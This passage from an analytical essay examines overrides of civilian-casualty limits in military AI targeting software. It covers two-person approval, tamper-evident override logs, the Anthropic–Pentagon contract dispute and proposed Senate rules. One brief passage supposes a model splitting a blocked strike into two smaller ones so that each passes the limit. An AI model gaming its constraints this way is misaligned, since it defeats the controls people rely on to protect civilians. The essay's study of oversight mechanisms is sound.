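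How far people defer also depends on what they know and whom they can ask. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, a stranger who said he was a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one prepared to do it before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. An operator who understands collateral damage estimates and can telephone someone at headquarters may be better able to refuse a commander.

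The order in which people answer also matters. In American courts-martial, the members vote by secret written ballot, and the most junior member counts the votes. An override system could copy this by having each approver enter a decision and a reason before seeing the other's. The operator would still know that his commander writes his performance report, so the system would also have to hide from her who refused. That is impossible with only two approvers, because if the commander approved, she would know that the operator had refused.

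### What would a second approver have cost in Iran?

General Dan Caine said at a briefing on 2 March 2026 that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). That is about one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how long anyone had to review each target. Caine also said that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, so staff could have found time for a second review of most of those targets before the war began.

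The pace later slowed but stayed high. By 11 March the total was over 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at 11,000 by 28 March, and the command reported more than 13,000 by 6 April. Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026) gives the same round figure for all 38 days of major combat, or about one target every four minutes.

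About 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets, which appeared after aircraft were already in the air, according to Joint Base San Antonio. That is roughly 105 a day that nobody could have reviewed weeks earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check intelligence. His complaint applies more to these targets than to those planned long in advance.

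Nobody has publicly established how much of this pace was due to AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, credits Maven with helping to strike the first 1,000 targets, which could mean anything from sorting images to proposing the target. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

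Requiring a second person to approve overrides would take much less staff time than a second review of every strike. Suppose software blocks 100 of 1,000 proposed strikes in a day, and commanders ask to override half of those blocks. If the second approver spends twenty minutes on each request, the 50 requests take about 17 hours. Giving every strike the same review would take about 333 hours, or 28 people on twelve-hour shifts.

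Requiring a second person to approve an override helps only if enough staff are available to review it. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. That person could handle 36 requests in a twelve-hour shift, with no time for anything else. Software can also reduce the number of possible reviewers. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. An army that saves so many staff could keep some of them as second approvers, but it has to decide to do so before a war.

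### When nobody answers the radio

A second approver at headquarters can't review an override if the brigade can't reach headquarters. Keeping the strike blocked is the safest default for the people in the apartment block. But then an enemy can prevent overrides by jamming the radio, and the commander has another reason to telephone the artillery instead. If the rules let her override alone whenever the link fails, she has an incentive to report that it has failed. The software could test the link itself, but it can't tell jamming from a cable that someone has unplugged.

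Losing contact also cuts people off from information that might change their minds. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators knew less about the aircraft around them. Even if two people in the battery had been required to approve the shot, both could have lacked the information they needed.

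A small unit may not have a suitable second person. In a squad pinned down by a machine gun, the sergeant could ask a corporal to enter the second code, but the corporal is under the same fire and used to obeying him. For many years the US Navy kept coded locks off its missile submarines, partly because a submarine might lose contact with the shore. Instead, it required several crew members to act together. Unlike a submarine, a squad usually doesn't have enough officers for that.

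An army could approve some overrides in advance. Before a patrol leaves, headquarters might allow the squad to exceed the limit of ten by a stated amount, on a named street, until dark. This keeps a distant person involved, but that person has to decide before anyone knows who will be in the house.

Arkin's design requires both authorisations to come from outside the weapon, so if a drone loses its link, nobody can override its block until the link returns.

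### Who should the second person be?

Senator Gillibrand's bill would require uncertain or anomalous outputs from military AI to go to a person for additional review. Just Security points out that the Senate bills do not specify how much time, information and independence reviewers need. The possible second approvers differ mainly in how much of each they have.

| Second approver | Main advantage | Main weakness |
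|---|---|---|
| Another officer in the unit | Knows the situation and can answer within a minute or two | Relies on the same reports, and may report to the officer who wants the strike |
| A legal adviser | Can question whether the expected harm is excessive | Usually depends on the unit's account of the facts |
| Someone outside the chain of command | Has less stake in the strike and can use other sources | Takes longer to reach and knows less about the fighting |

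A second officer from the same unit is the weakest choice for approving an override of a casualty threshold. Requiring one protects against a stolen code or an accidental entry, but that officer has probably heard the same patrol report as the first and wants to stop the same rockets.

Armies already have legal advisers, and Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make them available to commanders. The commander normally makes the decision, so giving the adviser one of the two codes would turn advice into a veto, which many officers would resist. A lawyer's independence also depends on who can remove him. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force.

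An approver outside the chain of command, such as a civilian-harm specialist in the defence ministry or an officer who works for an inspector general, is outside the commander's control but still under the government's control. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration fired inspectors general and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force.

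The best second approver probably depends on why the software blocked the strike. The brigade commander disputes a fact, whether anyone is still in the building. A lawyer can't settle that, but an analyst at headquarters with live drone video might, within the twenty minutes available. The analyst should look at the video before hearing what the patrol reported, since otherwise the check would resemble the ones most of the nurses did. If the commander accepts the estimate of fourteen deaths but argues that destroying the launcher is worth them, a lawyer or a more senior commander is a better second approver. The software could send each request to the right person because it already identifies which constraint blocked the strike.

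An army could also use invented target files to test whether approvers decide independently. Suppose it sends each pair 200 requests that they ought to refuse, and each person wrongly approves 20. If the two decide independently, they should both approve the same request about twice. Eleven joint approvals is about what we would expect if one person copied the other's decision on half of the requests.

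## What would an override log record, and who would read it?

Suppose the brigade commander gets her override, and shells destroy the launcher in the courtyard. Three months later, a family reports that two relatives died in the basement of the apartment building. An investigator has to find out what the software blocked, what the commander knew when she overrode it, and who checked her reasons. By then memories have faded and technicians have updated the software several times. The investigator depends on the override log, which records who ordered each override, when, why and on what information.

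### One entry in the log

The table shows an entry for this strike, with invented details. The second approver is an analyst at headquarters who can watch live drone video.

| Field | Entry 212 |
|---|---|
| Blocked action | 14:02, release of the launcher's coordinates to an artillery battery |
| Rule | Limit of ten expected civilian deaths, set by the defence ministry |
| Estimate | Fourteen deaths, from the population table |
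| Sensor data | Rocket launcher, 97 percent certain; drone video saved |
| Versions | Targeting software 8.1; no-strike list of 3 May; population table of January |
| Alternatives | Smaller warhead, estimate eight; none in range |
| Commander's reason | Patrol reported at 09:40 that residents had left; launcher fired on the town at 13:05 |
| Her stated chance that the building is empty | 80 percent |
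| First approval | Brigade commander, 14:06 |
| Second approval | Analyst, 14:15, after seven minutes of video and before reading the patrol's report: nobody visible, basement not visible |
| Release | 14:17 |

An investigator can use the version numbers to rerun the estimate with the January table, even if the brigade now uses a newer one. Attestation could confirm that the brigade was running version 8.1. The line on alternatives matters because the law requires the commander to choose the least harmful means that will do the job. Without that line, nobody could tell later whether she had overlooked a smaller warhead.

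The stated chance of 80 percent is useful only alongside many other entries, because her superior can then compare such estimates with how often the buildings turned out to be empty.

Staff record the outcome in new entries, since editing entry 212 would erase the record of what people believed at 14:17. Entry 219 might note that video shows the launcher destroyed. The family's report, arriving three months later, would get its own number and refer back to 212.

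The log should also record blocks that nobody overrode. Without them, an army can't compare how often justified and mistaken blocks are overridden. They also help to reveal bypasses. If the log showed a block at 14:02 and no override, but the battery's own records showed it firing at the same courtyard at 14:20, someone probably bypassed the system by telephoning the gunners. The log should include dismissed warnings too. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that did not block anything, so a log of only overridden blocks would have missed them.

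### How a changed entry shows

After the family's report, someone in the brigade might want to change the estimate in entry 212 from fourteen to nine. In an ordinary file, nobody would notice. Tamper-evident logging makes the change detectable by means of a hash function, a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a different one. Each entry's code, h, depends on the entry and on the code before it:

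hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In a toy version, the log computes each new code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the estimate in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the code before entry 212 is 23.

| Entry | Estimate | Original code | Code if the 14 becomes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 14 | 7 × 23 + 14 = 175, so 75 | 7 × 23 + 9 = 170, so 70 |
| 213 | 6 | 7 × 75 + 6 = 531, so 31 | 7 × 70 + 6 = 496, so 96 |
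| 214 | 11 | 7 × 31 + 11 = 228, so 28 | 7 × 96 + 11 = 683, so 83 |

If the forger changes only the estimate, the stored code of 75 no longer matches entry 212. If he changes that code to 70, the code of entry 213 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But he can recalculate all the codes, which makes the log consistent again. The final code is then 83 instead of 28, and only someone who kept the 28 will notice.

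The brigade therefore has to send its latest code to someone it doesn't control. It should do so after every override, because staff can still rewrite anything entered since the last code was sent. A full copy held elsewhere is better, since a code can show that someone changed the log but can't restore the original. With only a hundred possible codes, a forger could easily find a false entry that produces the right one. Real hash functions produce far longer codes, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern function such as SHA-256.

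### What the codes cannot show

A chain of codes preserves an entry even if it was false when written. In November 2021 the New York Times reported on an American air strike that killed dozens of people near Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019. An Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, had told Senate staff that a unit deliberately entered false information in its strike log. A later Army review found delays and gaps in the reporting but no evidence that anyone had meant to conceal what happened. If Korsak was right, hashing would not have helped, because the information was already false when the unit entered it.

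An investigator also can't use the codes to detect an event that nobody entered. If the brigade fires a shot after entry 212 and doesn't record it, the next entry is still numbered 213, so the log shows no gap. To find that shot, the investigator needs a second source, such as ammunition counts, the battery's own records or a recorder on the weapon.

### Recorders for robots and weapons

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements, which investigators use to reconstruct crashes. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems. They argued that it would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible.

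Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft technical standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. In their example, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and user commands, such as "Halt", as they arrive. The robot can also store a code for each decision, with a reason in words. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, would add the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, but leave open which data to store and how often.

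The draft standard would need several changes before the brigade could use it. It makes recording decisions and reasons optional. It requires the responsible person's name, but only once for the whole robot, whereas an override log needs names for each decision. Each record has a check code from a non-cryptographic hash function, which catches accidental damage but offers little protection against forgery. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records. This suits an investigator who reaches a broken robot the same day, but the records may be gone if the investigator only hears about the deaths in the basement three months later.

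An older scheme, designed for weapons, deals with forgery directly. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) calls for a treaty under which a person selects every target and starts every attack. Inspectors can't verify this in advance, because a remotely controlled drone may need only new software to attack on its own, so the paper proposes checking attacks afterwards.

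In their scheme, the control station saves the video and data that the operator saw, a film of his hands on the controls, his commands, and codes identifying him and his commander. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores only the hash of the record and the time of the command. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections. If someone later suspects that a machine attacked on its own, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of the shot and receives the code from the control station. If the weapon fired before the operator gave the command, comparing the times will show this.

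The hash contains no usable intelligence, so the state can release it during a war and hand over the record later. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its data to the control station beforehand. The scheme exists only as a concept, and Altmann says researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating.

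Most of this would work for the brigade. A foreign inspectorate, or a parliamentary committee at home, could hold the hash of entry 212 without learning where the launcher was. If the ministry later denied that the entry existed, the hash would contradict it. But nobody can recover the entry from its hash, so the ministry could still withhold it. The scheme can also help establish that a person ordered the strike, but not whether that person had good reason to, which is what the investigator wants to know.

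### Evidence for or against an officer

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches of the law by forces under their command and, where necessary, suppress and report them. A commander who learns that subordinates have committed a breach, or are about to, must act. Under article 86, a superior who knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led him to that conclusion, shares responsibility if he did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. Customary law has a similar rule, and Just Security notes that command responsibility applies whether or not the forces use AI.

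The log helps show what information a superior had. Suppose a major overrides the limit thirty times in a week, citing the same patrol each time, and the system notifies his general of every override. If those strikes were unlawful, the general could hardly claim he had no sign of a problem. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2001 Čelebići appeal judgment that such information need only be available to the superior, who may be responsible even if he never read it. It did not make failing to seek information an offence in itself. A general might therefore prefer a system that sends him nothing, which is a reason to make the notices automatic.

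Overriding the limit of ten does not in itself break the law. The brigade commander's own guilt depends mainly on what she expected. Article 85 makes it a grave breach, the Protocol's category for war crimes, to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Entry 212 contains evidence on both sides. She had a patrol's report, no smaller warhead was in range, and an analyst saw nobody. But she accepted a one in five chance that the residents were still there, and the analyst had warned that the basement was out of view.

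Courts are supposed to judge an officer on what was known at the time. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway as they retreated from a Soviet advance that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given how the situation had looked to him. A log made at the time would be better evidence for such a defence than an officer's memory, and it would stop a dishonest officer from inventing a patrol report afterwards.

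Others may share the blame. Arkin and colleagues wrote that an override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, and that its operators "must accept all responsibility for their actions". They also wrote that the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code are responsible for that work. If a faulty population table led to the deaths in the basement, the version numbers in entry 212 would help to identify whoever approved it.

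### What a log costs

An enemy who captures the brigade's computer could learn which rules limit it, what its sensors can detect and whose reports it relies on. The danger is realistic. In 2001 a damaged American surveillance aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan before its crew had destroyed all the secret material on board. The brigade can reduce the risk by encrypting each log entry with a public key and keeping the matching private key at headquarters. The computer could then add entries but not reopen old ones. Commanders would still want some recent entries in readable form, and those would remain exposed.

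The log could also make officers reluctant to override when they should. On the invented figures used earlier, the expected civilian death toll is 2.8 if the commander strikes the launcher and 5 if she holds fire. If she holds fire because she fears an inquiry, she protects her career but leaves the town at greater risk. She might instead telephone the artillery to make the strike, which would leave no entry in the override log. Recording the reasons for accepting a block as well would mean officers had to explain either choice, but it would add paperwork.

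Research on police cameras suggests that recording alone may change less than supporters or critics expect. In a randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, body cameras had no detectable effect on how often officers used force. The comparison is loose, because police work differs from war and the cameras recorded ordinary patrols as well as difficult decisions.

Some officers will write reasons mainly to protect themselves. If the software's menu of reasons includes "imminent threat", many will choose it. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they must explain it to someone whose views they don't know. People who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it. The software should therefore prompt for the reason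 before it offers the override, and the commander should not know which reader will get it. The times, video and version numbers are harder to slant because the system records them automatically.

Only the video is hard to store. A written entry might take 10 kilobytes, so a hundred blocks a day would take 1 megabyte. Half an hour of ordinary drone video for each block, at 5 megabits per second, would take about 112 gigabytes. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, note that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds. The brigade could store the video locally and send it on when the connection is good. The hundred codes take up 3,200 bytes, which even a poor radio link can carry.

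### Who would read it?

Arkin and colleagues wanted the system to notify military lawyers and "International Authorities" of each override, but they did not specify which authorities. The brigade's own staff could use the log to look for errors in the data, such as an old population table. A casualty investigator could start from a family's report and search the log for the strike, while an inspector general could look for patterns across brigades. US senators have proposed record-keeping rules for military AI, but the proposals include little about which information to keep, according to Just Security.

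American experience suggests that records alone don't lead to consequences. In December 2021 the New York Times published more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties, none of which included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Some of the strikes were surely lawful, and a lawful strike can kill civilians without anyone deserving punishment. But investigators often had little evidence beyond the military's own video and seldom spoke to survivors. An override log would only add to the military's own evidence, so the investigator in the example would still have to talk to the family.

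Such inquiries are also slow. *Minimizing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Greenberg, 2024) summarises a discussion among American officials, officers, lawyers and aid workers. They acknowledged criticism of the United States for failing to report civilian harm accurately or on time, and blamed bureaucracy, secrecy, pride and the difficulty of getting information out of a war zone. A good log would help with the last of these by speeding up the first hours of an inquiry, since investigators would not have to ask several offices which unit fired.

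The Pentagon had been building an organisation that could have read such logs. A 2022 plan created specialist staff throughout the military, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence followed in 2023. The Trump administration began dismantling this work in early 2025. On the administration's first day, officials received an order to submit plans for closing the centre, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), though a formal closure needs Congress's approval. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

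Hegseth made the cuts over the unanimous objections of the top commanders he had polled, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department was violating its civilian-harm policy and federal law, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. ProPublica reports that the inspector general called the protection work largely "inactive". So an internal reader could still criticise the department in 2026, but the report came more than a year after the cuts began.

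Nine people could read a useful share of the overrides from a large campaign. If software had blocked strikes on one in ten of the roughly 13,000 targets in Iran, and commanders had overridden half of those blocks, the log would contain 650 overrides. At four hours each, a full review would take 2,600 hours, or about seven weeks for nine people working full time. They could review a random tenth in less than a week, and could also review every strike that had prompted a report of civilian deaths. An AI assistant might help by finding entries with identical reasons or old data, as long as people also read some entries it had not flagged.

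The staff would also need permission to investigate. Two defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff are not allowed to look into major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the administration pushed him out, said the centre now had "little to no influence on or oversight or visibility on operations". An override log would be of little use to staff in that position, however well it was protected from forgery.

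Whoever defines the log also decides which deaths count. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the figure excludes everyone killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Just Security puts the death toll from those strikes at more than 200 and describes the dead as civilians. If the brigade's software classed everyone near a launcher as a fighter, it would estimate zero civilian deaths, so the limit of ten would never block the strike and the log would record no override.

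Whoever reads the log therefore needs access to the entries and enough independence to question how the army classifies people. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee is better placed to do this than the unit's own lawyer, if it can demand the video and open an inquiry without the commander's consent. In August 2026, Rose and Allam reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that a backlash over civilian deaths might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

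## Who could oblige a military to keep such constraints?

An army that no longer wants its limit of ten civilian deaths can usually find a way to remove it, so the limit may last only if someone outside the army can deter the army from removing it. A supplier could refuse to sell the software without the limit, a legislature could require it by law, and other states could demand it in a treaty. Companies, senators and diplomats tried to restrict military AI in 2026, but none has yet secured a limit on civilian deaths.

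### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited customers from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

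Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later court opinion's account of the dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

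In a public statement that day, Amodei wrote that the best AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons without any human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. A Pentagon spokesman had said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

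On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Congress created such powers mainly to guard against spying and sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She ruled that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it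 in their work for the department.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, a supplier's power to add a protective constraint can itself be a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic had said in court filings that it could not switch off or alter a model once the military was running it. But a supplier also trains the next version, and the military may not be able to tell what that version will refuse.

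On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

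### Should a company or a government set the limits?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a government that fights badly or cruelly, but not a company's chief executive. If suppliers are allowed to set limits on the use of force, the public has to live with whatever each supplier believes. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another company forbade the army to use its software to defend a particular ally. A commander also needs to know before a battle which tasks her software will perform, and separate rules from a dozen suppliers would make that harder.

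Anthropic's best argument is that it was declining to sell something, as companies often do, and that the Pentagon could buy from a competitor, which it did. A manufacturer also knows a good deal about how its product fails. An aircraft maker doesn't usurp the government's authority by stating a maximum speed, and Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rested partly on similar technical limits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

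"Any lawful use" also leaves much undecided. In early 2026, no American statute specifically prohibited autonomous weapons, and the main rule about them was a directive the Pentagon had written for itself. The appeal to elected government would be stronger if Congress had already settled the matter.

The two arguments conflict less than the lawsuit suggests. The Pentagon's argument is strong against a supplier that quietly changes a model or wants a say in a particular operation. It is weaker against terms that both sides read before signing, as they did here. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to protect the apartment block in the example, because the brigade's software only proposes targets and a commander decides, so neither prohibition would apply to it.

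A supplier's refusal also works only if its competitors refuse too. Suppose five companies could supply the software and each has an 80 percent chance of insisting on a limit. If they decide independently, the chance that all five insist on it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. After one has been labelled a security risk, the others are probably less likely to insist.

### OpenAI's contract and Microsoft's code

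OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract allows use for all lawful purposes and bars using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also named mass domestic surveillance as a red line, and tightened the contract's wording on surveillance after public criticism.

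Anthropic's terms prohibited a use unconditionally, while OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen it. That protects against a weaker future directive, but the existing directive permits autonomous weapons that pass a review.

OpenAI relied more on how it delivers its models. It would run them only in the cloud, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It would also keep control of its own safety software and involve security-cleared employees. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government would not force the company to make a model perform a task the model refused. If the contract secures this, it comes closer to making a model's refusal binding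 than anything Anthropic is known to have asked for. But the protection depends on what OpenAI trains its models to refuse, and a cloud-based model can still help choose targets.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, a technology magazine, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

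The rule about failing a task would help in the brigade. A model told to destroy the launcher under a limit of ten might otherwise split the strike into two smaller ones that each pass. Under Microsoft's draft, it should instead report that it cannot do the job. But the commander can still ask whoever controls the limit to raise it, and a code that puts human control first gives the model little reason to object.

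Companies also respond to what their customers pay for. Just Security puts the Pentagon's investment in AI at over $13 billion for the 2026 financial year, and argues that civilian protection should be one of the purchasing criteria. A supplier would have a reason to build better constraints if it could win a contract by showing fewer mistaken strikes on civilians, but that depends on the buyer wanting those constraints.

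### The Pentagon's own directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as human-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the officials' review when there is an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

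The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a drone that hunts vehicles. But it also lets officials decide case by case how much judgement is enough.

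The directive does constrain the machine. An autonomous weapon has to finish its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before it continues. A loitering munition that drifts out of its permitted area must therefore stop its attack unless its operator tells it to continue.

The directive is a weak constraint on the Pentagon because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. It also covers weapons but not most decision-support software, so the brigade's software could propose 1,000 targets a day without needing the senior officials' approval.

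### Five bills in the Senate

Five Senate bills in May and June 2026 proposed turning parts of this policy into law. They differ mainly in how easily the Pentagon could avoid the rules and what it would have to prove. The table is based on Just Security's comparison.

| Sponsors | Exceptions | Testing | Responsibility and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | The secretary can waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances | For a waiver, an error rate no higher than a trained operator's | Almost nothing beyond the bill's three prohibitions |
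| Schiff | None reported | Realistic conditions, with civilians present | A named commander for each engagement or class of engagements; a store of incident reports |
| Kelly | None reported | Features that help people understand and supervise the system | Records of targeting decisions |
| Gillibrand | The Pentagon can delay telling Congress about some uses | Throughout the system's life | Documents and audits for the most consequential uses |
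| Coons and Reed | Several types of system, including some that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" | Throughout the system's life | Monitoring and incident reports |

A machine could pass Slotkin's error-rate test while misidentifying more civilians than a trained operator does. Suppose the operator makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, of which 18 are missed tanks and two are civilians misidentified as fighters. A machine that makes 15 mistakes in 1,000 decisions has a lower error rate even if ten of them are misidentified civilians. The test would protect civilians only if the Pentagon compared the rates of misidentified civilians separately.

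Schiff's bill would require a named commander to be responsible, which would make it harder for everyone involved to blame the software. The bill would add little in the case of the strike on the launcher, since the brigade commander has plainly made the decision. It would matter more for loitering munitions that choose their own targets. But the bill allows one commander to be responsible for a whole "class of engagements", and a general who answers for 400 drone attacks in a month cannot have examined many of them.

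The Coons and Reed exemption applies only to systems under continuous human supervision, and the Pentagon must first notify Congress and give it a chance to object. This involves a body outside the executive branch, but Congress would still depend on the Pentagon's evidence that a weapon was safer than the alternative.

None of the bills systematically requires an assessment of a system's effect on civilians before the Pentagon fields it. They also don't address the pace of strikes, although Airwars called the 17,000 targets that the United States and Israel hit in Iran over 40 days "near unprecedented in modern conflict". Just Security's comparison mentions no casualty threshold in any of the bills.

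### The defence bill for 2027

The defence authorisation bill is the most practical vehicle for such rules because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft's section on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follows the Coons and Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, so the rules had support from both parties. The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

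Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind the choice of targets. It would also review autonomous weapons and targeting AI and sort them into two tiers by how much human judgement they need. The Senate draft prohibits using these technologies in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Its ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement has no waiver.

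Under the testing requirement, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request for the year would cut the director's office by two-thirds.

One section of the House of Representatives' version would instead require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. This would cover the brigade's software. The Pentagon would have to include rules on human responsibility, audits and human intervention, but it would write those rules itself.

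By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, describes it as a House-Senate agreement on the funding she examined, but says the two chambers still seemed to be on different paths because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open.

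Smith's account concentrates on space programmes and does not mention the rules on military AI, so it is uncertain which of those rules, including the ban without a waiver, survived the negotiations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on the autonomy of unmanned ships. The Senate's AI provisions were still proposals on 8 December, and the directive was still in force.

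A statute would be harder to escape than a directive, because the Pentagon could not repeal it alone. But the department's inspector general found in May that the Pentagon was already violating federal law on civilian harm. Enforcing a legal limit of ten would require someone with the power to discover a breach and a reason to act on it, such as a committee that could withhold money.

Congress could also impose constraints on foreign armies by attaching conditions to exports. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, but Just Security finds that transfers of military AI have no standards comparable to those for conventional arms.

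### The talks in Geneva

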